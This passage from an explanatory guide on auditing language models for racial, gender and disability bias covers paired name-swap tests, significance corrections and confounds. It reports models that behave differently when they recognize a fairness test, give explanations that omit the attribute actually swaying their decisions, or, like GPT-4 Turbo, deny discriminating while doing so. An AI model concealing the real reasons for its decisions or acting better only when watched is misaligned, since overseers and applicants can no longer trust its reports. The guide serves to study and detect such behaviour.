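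Repeating the same few cases does not solve this problem. Young and Matthews sent six cases of their own to each model many times. If a patient's race had no effect, all six cases would still lean the same way by chance 2 times in 64. When each case counts once, the smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 0.031, however many responses are collected, so Young and Matthews relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

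### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the auditor had tested nine ethnic groups instead of two. Nine groups form 36 pairs, and A against B would be only one of them. If no group had an advantage and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 84%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 36 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, so the result in the running example, with a *p*-value of 0.0016, is narrowly not significant. An auditor who expected to make 36 comparisons should have planned for about 1,600 pairs instead of 780.

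A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of comparisons. If the comparison of A with B had the second-smallest *p*-value of the 36, its threshold would be 0.0028 and the result would pass.

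If the auditor had named A against B in advance as the main comparison, it would have needed no correction. The same 90 discordant pairs can therefore be significant or not, depending on the auditor's plan. Readers can't interpret the *p*-value unless they know how many comparisons the auditor made.

Strict thresholds also limit what an audit can find. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for many possible biases at once and used a threshold of about 0.001. They estimate that, even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 4 to 5 points. Such a search would often miss a real gap of 3 points.

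### Racial gaps in fourteen hiring models

Gao and colleagues had far more data than the auditor in the running example. They took 6,006 real US job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, decided whether to call each applicant. These are six of the results:

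| Model | Only the white name got a callback | Only the Black name got a callback | White minus Black (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favored white names. Nine of the others favored Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps, those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were not significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models. In the gender comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

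The direction of the discordant pairs matters as well as their number. GPT-oss-120b changed its decision with the name in 12% of pairs, but almost equally often in each direction. Gemma 4 31B changed its decision in only 2% of pairs, but nearly two-thirds of those changes favored the Black name, a significant imbalance. Counting only the changed decisions would have made GPT-oss-120b look more biased than Gemma 4 31B.

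The four pairs for each posting are not independent, because a posting that makes a model strict affects all four. The researchers therefore resampled whole postings. They repeated the following 2,000 times: draw 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo lay between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

Gao and colleagues note that this gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large US employers. The comparison depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or relative to the callback rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo called back about 91% of all applicants, so white names got only about 2% more callbacks. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks were rare, so a gap of about 3 points meant that white names got 50% more callbacks.

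The researchers interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in training. The evidence that newer models rarely favor white names in this task is strong, since it covers thirteen models from eight companies, but only one model represents the earlier generation.

### Stated attributes and the effect of post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied more occupations and compared models before and after the later stages of their training. They generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations and made eight versions of each candidate, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

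Every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The audit therefore measures whether models use these attributes when they are stated, not whether models infer them from cues. An employer who removes such statements from applications can't assume the effects would be the same size.

Because the two candidates in a pair had different qualifications, the researchers used a logistic regression instead of simply counting discordant pairs. The regression estimates how much each difference between the candidates changes the log odds of choosing one over the other. For the 20 instruction-tuned models, being a woman added 0.119 to the log odds, which raises the odds of being chosen by about 13%. If a man and a woman had the same qualifications, the average model would choose the woman about 53% of the time. The odds advantage for Black candidates was 8%, and the odds penalty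 for disabled candidates was 6%. An extra year of education had about the same effect as being a woman.

The effects behind these averages varied by model and by résumé. All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, but some favored disabled candidates while others penalized them. When a candidate had no work experience, the advantage for women fell from about 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disability rose from about 7% to 11%.

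A base model has only learned to continue text. Companies then give it further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and behave as people want. The researchers compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions. Converting their estimates into changes in the odds gives these figures:

| Difference between candidates | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
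| Woman instead of man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black instead of white | +1.9% | +10.1% |
| Disabled instead of not disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% |
| One more year of education | +2.2% | +10.2% |

On the log-odds scale, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. The researchers conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographics.

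Post-training made demographics matter more to the decisions, but the last row of the table shows that much of the increase came with a general increase in sensitivity to the résumé. The base models' choices were close to random and barely depended on qualifications, whereas the instruction-tuned models' choices depended much more on everything in the résumé. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as 1.2 years of education with the base models and 1.3 years with the tuned ones. The penalty for disability fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Measured against grades, however, the advantage for women grew from 0.18 to 0.25 standard deviations.

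Wang and colleagues also looked for the reason disability differs from race and gender. They examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2. In the safety portion of that data, conversations advocating equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the results, but confirming that it is the cause would require training a model on different data.

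### Mortgage decisions that disadvantage Black applicants

The models in the mortgage audit treated Black applicants worse. Bowen and colleagues created 6,000 prompts from 1,000 real 2022 loan applications by varying the applicant's race and credit score. When the application stated the applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate. When the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate, it replied that it relied on "objective criteria" and ignored personal characteristics.

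The effects were much smaller when only a name indicated race. For Black names, approvals were 1.3 points lower and interest rates were 0.10 points higher, which is 15% and 29% of the effects of stated race. A name is a less certain signal of race than a statement, but a model may also treat the two differently. Either way, an audit that states the attribute can greatly overestimate the effect when the model has to infer it.

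Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all suggested higher rates for Black applicants, so the result is not limited to GPT-4 Turbo. Model age alone doesn't explain it either. In several of these audits, versions of GPT-3.5 gave minority applicants higher ratings for teaching jobs, favored white names for jobs at large companies, and treated Black mortgage applicants worse. The versions and prompts differed, but an auditor can't predict a model's behavior in one task from its behavior in another.

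The effect also depended on the instructions. Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The gap in approvals disappeared, but the gap in interest rates fell only from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An auditor who checked only approvals would have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

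## Checking that the audit measured the attribute and not the test

The three-point gap in the running example is probably not due to chance, but the audit shows only that changing the names changed some of the decisions. The model might have responded to something other than the demographic attribute that the names suggest, or the gap might depend on how the auditor worded the question. Flaws in a test can also hide a real influence, so a finding of no difference needs the same checks.

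### Names that also signal class or foreignness

A name can suggest a person's social class, age or birthplace as well as their ethnicity. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked four models and ten people what the names in their audit suggested. Both groups identified the intended race for every name, but the names' perceived social status varied with race. Two of the models also judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models also favor popular names and names that suggest an older person.

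An auditor can separate class from ethnicity by choosing high-status and low-status names for each ethnic group. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) uses this design in Chile to separate class from gender. In the running example, class would be the more likely explanation if the gap disappeared when the auditor compared A and B names of equal status.

Elite names are often rare, so a model could also respond to their rarity. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) therefore compared elite Chilean surnames with common surnames and with other rare ones. Eight models divided 100 points among levels of status for each surname. All eight gave the elite surnames more high-status points than the other rare surnames, so rarity alone can't explain the association. Yet the surnames barely affected decisions about otherwise identical applications. For five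 of the models, the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations between decisions for elite and common surnames.

### Different cues for the same group

A model's responses to even well-chosen names may not predict its responses to other cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The correct answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signaled race through a name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation with a user of that race, or a dialect.

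In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The results for gender were just as inconsistent. An audit that used only one cue would have contradicted the direction of most cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Names rarely differed from the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations.

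One reason is that some cues are much weaker than others. GPT-5.2 correctly inferred that a user was Black from 99% of the explicit statements, but from only 9–36% of the names, depending on the list, and from less than 2% of the conversations. Cues also change other features of the text. OLMo 2, an open model, never guessed that a user was Black from African American English, but the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The wording itself could have caused that difference.

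An auditor should therefore use several cues, report the result for each one, and check whether the model can identify the group from each cue. This check can also reveal a problem with the reference group. When Keita and colleagues ran it on their résumés, four models identified the group nearly every time for the Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered "cannot tell". Comparing Black and white versions may then mean comparing an applicant whose race is clear to the model with one whose race is not.

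### Question format

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) showed that an audit's result can reverse depending on whether a model rates people one at a time or ranks them side by side. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for charitable aid, with names signaling race and gender. When the models rated each request from 1 to 5, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than white claimants, and Black claimants 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked the requests, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, and Black claimants placed about the same as white claimants. The effects were small, but an auditor who used only one format could have reported either favoritism toward Asian claimants or a penalty against them, depending on the format.

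*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. It used 12 cases from each field and presented each case under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked cases in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

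They planned 36 comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in each field and format. None of the differences was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the difference that Lukk found. The gap in rankings was 0.03 positions, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.20. The models' yes-or-no decisions showed no gap either, and having the models submit their decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, did not change the results.

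The charity requests may explain the original reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them to their five models, the effects had the same directions as before, although both confidence intervals included zero. The reversal may also be explained by Vohra and Ravikiran's own rankings allowing ties, because forcing a model to separate equal candidates can create a gap. Chen and Xiao had models choose between résumés with and without cues to the applicant's background. When the models could not declare ties, one comparison found that they chose the other candidates about two-fifths as often as Anglo candidates (a selection-rate ratio of 0.39). When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the gap disappeared.

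Forcing a choice is sometimes better than allowing ties, because an employer with one vacancy has to choose someone, and then even an arbitrary preference affects who gets hired. The auditor should use the employer's own format for the main result and a second format to see how well the result generalizes.

### List position

When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first. This order effect can persist when ties are allowed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking experiment, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), about twice the largest demographic effect. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

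*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found a larger position effect when 20 models chose between two people for benefits such as a promotion or a loan. The models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. They also chose women over men 56.4% of the time, even though each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped.

A model's preference for the first candidate shown can look like demographic bias if one group appears first more often. Suppose a model has no ethnic preference but picks the first candidate 57% of the time. If applicants with A names come first in 80% of the pairs, they will win 0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 43%, or about 54%, and those with B names will win 46%. Showing every pair in both orders brings both figures to 50%. The auditor can detect a position effect by checking how often reversing the order changes the winner.

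### Models that recognize a fairness test

Putting the same application under several names in one prompt makes the purpose of the test obvious. When Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people whose requests differed only in a name that signaled race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In a version that disguised the test by also giving the people in each prompt different needs, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

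One explanation is that models recognize the obvious test and behave better. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use at rates well above chance. Recognizing a test can also change their answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), models wrote "they" more often and "he" less often when a prompt resembled a test for gender bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias in a donation task that did not involve demographics.

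However, equal treatment is also the right answer when applicants differ only in their names. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the obvious test with applicants of the same race and gender who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The models tied all of them too, so the ties are not specific to race. Lukk had found few equal splits when requests differed in the cause of the person's need, but a cause, unlike a hobby, could reasonably affect the decision.

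The hobby test does not rule out the possibility that the models tied the applicants because they recognized a test, either. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what the requests were for, the models described 89% of both the race and the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The experiment never separated identical applications from a recognizable test, so it can't show which one produced the ties. Whichever did, a tie doesn't show which applicant the model would prefer if the applications differed.

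An auditor can disguise a side-by-side test by using four applications of different quality. In the first prompt, the auditor puts a white name on the strongest application, a Black name on the second, a Hispanic name on the third and an Asian name on the weakest. In each later prompt, every group moves down one application, and the group that had the weakest gets the strongest. After four prompts, every group has had every application once, so no group has had better applications overall.

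The auditor also needs to check that the disguise worked, and the result can depend on how the question is worded. Given a list of possible purposes, the models in the study called 70% of the disguised comparisons fairness tests, but they also called 74% of placebo comparisons fairness tests, even though race and gender did not vary in those. When the models described the purpose in their own words, the figures fell to 2% and 5%, so the list had apparently suggested the answer. For applications shown one at a time, none of the models' own descriptions mentioned a fairness test, which is reassuring for name-swap audits that send each version separately.

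### Unbalanced subsamples

An audit can start with matched applications and lose the match when the auditor analyzes only some of them. Vohra and Ravikiran found this problem in their own data. They had tested reworded rating instructions on part of the hiring sample, and one rewording appeared to harm Black applicants, with an effect of −0.32.

The rule for choosing this smaller sample had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, applications that received Black names averaged 2.96 out of 5, and those that received white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to −0.01. They then reran the test with an equal number of names from each group on every application and again found almost no effect.

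An auditor can catch this problem by comparing the groups' average baseline scores in every subsample. Missing answers can cause the same problem. If the model in the running example fails to answer for the B version of a résumé, the auditor should report the failure and leave both versions out of the paired comparison, because keeping the A version would mean comparing different sets of résumés.

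### Spreads across many groups

Audits with more than two groups often report the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. This difference grows with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike, because a very high or very low score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more scores.

In an early draft, Morla and colleagues made this mistake by comparing the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But a ratio of about 2.25 is expected without any bias. If a model's scores vary randomly around the same average in a normal distribution, the expected difference between two scores is 1.13 standard deviations and the expected spread of six is 2.53. Nearly all of the apparent disparity therefore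 came from comparing six scores with two.

The correct comparison is with the spread of six scores that differ only by random variation. This correction moved 22 of 40 results from above the noise level to at or below it.

A large spread also does not show that the same group does badly each time. To test for a consistent difference, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each case thousands of times and recalculated the group averages. If the labels made no difference, the real averages should have been about as close together as the shuffled ones. Of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four showed a significant difference, all in hiring. In those four, names suggesting white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. With only five names per group, the study can't fully separate the effect of a group from the effects of particular names.

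The 7-point gap in the Singapore résumé study is a spread across eight groups, so it also needs comparing with the spread that noise alone would produce across that many groups. But Indian and Malay candidates placed low in both formats that Tan and colleagues used, and random variation would be unlikely to produce the same pattern twice.

### Too few cases

Morla and colleagues calculated how often their shuffling test would detect a shift in one group's scores equal to half the standard deviation of the model's random variation. With two runs of each prompt, the test would detect the shift 33% of the time for 12 cases and 66% of the time for 24. The detection rate reached 97% with about 50 cases run twice or 36 cases run three times.

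Vohra and Ravikiran's 40,726 requests used only 12 cases in each field. The models shortlisted 56% of the job applicants, but that average doesn't show how many cases were borderline. A model that always accepted seven of the 12 and always rejected the other five would shortlist 58%, whatever names the applicants had. The researchers left out each case in turn to check whether any one was responsible for their results, and the estimates barely changed. This check can't show what would happen with a different set of cases.

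### What a finding of no difference can exclude

A test may find no significant difference because there is none or because the test is too insensitive. An auditor can check this by planting a disparity of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. If a model showed no gap on the 1,000 résumés, the auditor could change 30 approvals under B names to rejections. The analysis should then report a gap of about 3 points.

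Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval included zero. So the analysis could detect large disparities, but could not reliably detect ones as small as those in the charity study.

An auditor can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a gap of a given size or larger. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can conclude that any gap is smaller than the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

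Suppose an auditor sets a margin of 2 points, tests another model on 1,000 résumés, and finds a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.94. The gap is not significant, but its 90% interval runs from −1.05 to 2.05, so the test narrowly fails to rule out a gap large enough to matter. With 4,000 résumés, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.3, well inside the margin.

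Vohra and Ravikiran used margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, both taken from the charity study. In hiring, the data ruled out rating gaps larger than 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a gap as large as the margin. After seeing that result, the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked positions and could then rule out gaps larger than 0.052. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a gap as large as the one in the charity study.

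A lack of significance also does not mean that the effect is zero. In lending, Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher than white applicants', and the confidence interval (0.016 to 0.074) excluded zero. The difference would have been significant as a single planned comparison, but it was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons.

An audit can rule out an effect on one outcome but not on another. Young and Matthews showed that differences in models' pain ratings between demographic groups were smaller than one point out of 10, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to recommend strong opioids. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no bias in hiring in India when models had a clear job description, but notes that a lack of significant results does not prove neutrality.

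### Weighing the nulls against the positive audits

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for hiring is fairly precise. The confidence interval for the racial gap in yes-or-no decisions ran from −0.5 to 0.2 percentage points, so their study would have detected an average gap of 1.6 points, the size that Gao and colleagues found for GLM-5.1. Both results can be correct, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, not including GLM-5.1, on 12 cases, whereas Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings.

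The lending results differ in more ways. The largest gap in the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues came from GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, when the application stated the applicant's race. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, turned reasoning off where they could, and wrote short prompts that lacked the realistic context in which Karvonen and Marks found bias. Because the conditions differed, the null and positive results can both be correct.

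The studies' results are more consistent in direction than in statistical significance. Black claimants and applicants received slightly higher ratings in both the charity study and the hiring study that found no significant effect, and white men's names scored lowest in Morla and colleagues' significant results. This pattern suggests that recent models often slightly favor minority applicants when they rate people one at a time, but it does not predict what a particular model will do. In Young and Matthews's tests, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings. An employer therefore needs an audit of the model, prompt and settings it uses.

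Anyone judging such an audit can work through these questions:

| Question | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Do the names differ in class, age or familiarity? | The gap shrinks among names of equal status | Vary status within each group |
| Does another cue give the same result? | The gap reverses, or the model can't identify the group | Test several cues and report each |
| Does the result depend on the format? | The gap appears only when ties are forbidden | Use the employer's format, then a second one |
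| Is the order balanced? | Reversing the order changes the winner | Show every pair in both orders |
| Is the test obvious to the model? | Nearly every comparison is a tie | Send versions separately or disguise the comparison |
| Did all groups get the same applications? | Baseline scores differ between groups | Rebalance every subsample |
| Is a spread across groups larger than noise? | The noise measure uses only two runs | Compare it with noise across the same number of groups |
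| Are there enough different cases? | Thousands of requests come from a dozen cases | Add cases before adding repeats |
| What does a null result exclude? | The audit reports only "not significant" | Plant a disparity and test against a margin set in advance |

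## Comparing the decisions with the model's written reasoning

A name-swap audit that passes these checks shows that an attribute influences the model's decisions, but not whether the model's written reasoning cites it. To find out, the auditor can read the explanations the model wrote for both versions of each discordant pair. If the explanations don't cite the attribute as a reason, the influence is unverbalized.

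In the running example, the auditor would read the 180 explanations for the 90 discordant pairs. None of them gives the applicant's name or ethnicity as a reason. The 910 résumés that got the same decision under both names are not useful here because the name may not have affected those decisions, in which case the model was right to leave it out.

The same is true of some of the 90 flips. They split 60 to 30, so the names changed about 30 decisions on balance, and the other 60 flips may be random. The auditor can conclude that the explanations leave out something that affects the decisions, but can't say that the name caused any particular applicant's rejection.

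### Earlier tests of unfaithful explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that chains of thought can be unfaithful. The study took ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence for choosing each one. A model could then choose the person its bias favored and cite the evidence for that person. Models sometimes did this, giving explanations that left out the social bias behind their answers.

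In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

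They also measured how well a model's explanations match the causes of its answers. The effect of a detail is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after changing it, which is 0 if the distribution stays the same. For the nurse question, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The researchers compared this number with how often the explanations cited the detail as a cause, and found that the explanations never cited gender as one.

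Another question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason, but when the researchers deleted the information about wealth, it often picked one of the men. A name swap can miss an influence like this because both versions contain a cue, but adding a version without any cue would reveal it.

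An auditor concerned with discrimination needs faithfulness figures for the protected attribute itself, because a model's overall score can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher overall than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's. The overall scores were also imprecise because they were based on only 30 questions.

Turpin and colleagues had designed their questions to produce unfaithful explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found unstated biases with ordinary prompts too. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but still omitted some influences. *Lie to Me* (2026) used hints planted in the prompt and found the problem in models from several families, with large differences between them.

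### Searching for influences automatically

In these tests, the researchers mostly knew which influence they were looking for. Arcuschin and colleagues built a system that proposes possible influences, tests them and checks the model's reasoning. Their definition of an unverbalized bias applies to any feature *c* of an application, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. Each application gets a positive version, in which the feature is present or stronger, and a negative version. *D*⁺ is the set of applications for which the model accepts only the positive version, and *D*⁻ the set for which it accepts only the negative one. The feature is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

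1. *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ in size, and McNemar's test finds the difference significant.
2. Among all the discordant pairs, the share in which either explanation cites *c* as a justification is at most τ, which the researchers set at 30%.

In the running example, the influence would count as unverbalized if the model cited ethnicity in no more than 27 of the 90 pairs. A 28th citation would change the verdict, so an auditor should report the citation rate as well. For most features the exact limit matters little, because models tend to cite a feature either rarely or more than half the time.

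The search starts by sorting the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and taking three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists features that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so they can't influence the list. o3 also writes instructions for adding and removing each feature, and a guide for spotting the feature in an explanation. GPT-4.1 mini then follows the instructions to write the two versions of each application.

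These rewrites often change too much. When the feature was the prestige of the applicant's school, the positive version had a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the negative one had an associate degree from a community college, so the level of the degree changed too. To catch such confounds, GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per feature on a five-point scale. A feature is kept only if at least 75% of its pairs get a 4 or 5. This filter removed 235 of 556 features, including about two-thirds of those for hiring.

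The model under test then judges the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of these responses, the system drops the feature without testing it, which saves money. The system tests the remaining features in stages, beginning with 200 applications. At each stage, GPT-5 mini reads the model's explanations for the discordant pairs, and the system drops any feature that the model cites too often.

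The system applies a Bonferroni correction for all the features that enter testing, so with 50 features the final threshold would be 0.001. Checking the results at every stage gives chance more opportunities to produce a false positive, so the early thresholds are much stricter. After a share *t* of the applications, the threshold is

2 × (1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that the final threshold requires. For a final threshold of 0.001, *z* is 3.29. Halfway through, a result must be 3.29/√0.5, or 4.65, standard deviations from zero, which means a *p*-value of about 3 in a million. The system also gives up on a feature if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%.

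### Influences that seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. It reported 52 unverbalized influences across the seven models, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Those for demographic attributes were as follows:

| Task | Attribute | Models affected (of 7) | Size (points) |
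|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gender | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Race or ethnicity | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | Gender | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Gender | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favored a minority. Four of these effects are not independent, since they come from different ways of signaling gender to Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring. But the direction was the same in models from several companies. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, though they have no direct evidence for this. Overcorrection would fit the increase that Wang and colleagues measured after post-training.

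The remaining six influences concerned English proficiency, formal writing and fluency in Spanish. QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, recommended résumés that mentioned Spanish 4 percentage points more often, although the job didn't require it. To see whether any second language would have the same effect, the researchers tested four languages on four other models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This hints that the models respond to ethnicity and not just to language skills, but none of these results passed the full set of tests.

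The explanations show how a model can reach opposite decisions without citing the attribute. Besides the loan application in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debt-to-income ratio in two ways, the researchers show one from a janitor named Andre Thompson, who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found this income implausibly high for a janitor, raised "potential fraud or misrepresentation" and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. Doubting a janitor's six-figure income is reasonable, so an auditor can see the problem only by comparing the two explanations.

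This pair alone doesn't prove that ethnicity caused the change, because the researchers collected only one response per version and used settings that let responses vary at random. The evidence comes from 1,490 such applications. Claude approved the minority versions 6 percentage points more often, but cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

### How reliable the search is

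To test the system, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 features, they told the model to favor one side or the other, and either to hide the bias or state it openly. The search caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. In the six misses, the detector wrongly counted related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as admissions.

This is good evidence that the system can distinguish hidden influences from stated ones when the influence is strong. The secret instructions were for the model to "always" approve or reject based on the feature, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system can find gaps of 2 or 3 points.

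The detector that reads the explanations also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labeled 100 explanations by hand, and GPT-5 mini agreed with their consensus on 84%, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that a rater achieves, was therefore (0.84 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.67. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, so the detector was not far behind them. It tended to classify what people considered mere mentions as admissions, which makes the search miss some hidden influences. It can also miss an indirect admission, in which the model cites something closely associated with a group instead of naming the group.

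The confidence intervals understate the evidence that the effects are real. Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter significance test. The effect of gender on GPT-4.1's loan decisions, for example, is 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. The two results differ because the researchers computed the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which ignores the pairing. In the running example, ignoring the pairing would give an interval of about −1.4 to 7.4 points instead of 1.15 to 4.85.

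The exact sizes of these effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading them as lower bounds because the strict thresholds exclude borderline results. The number of influences found is a lower bound for that reason, but a strict threshold also tends to select effects that chance has exaggerated, so the reported sizes may be too large.

Confounded versions are a more serious problem because a larger sample doesn't remove them. A person who checked 75 pairs gave ratings within one point of GPT-5.2's for 80% of them, so some bad pairs probably passed. In the researchers' example for formal writing, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants to take his family on vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the first and approved the second, and the mention of family may have mattered as much as the tone. Changes to names and pronouns are easier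 to control, so the demographic results are more reliable.

The search can also miss real influences. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. No two runs found the same effect in opposite directions. An auditor who has a particular attribute in mind should test it directly.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

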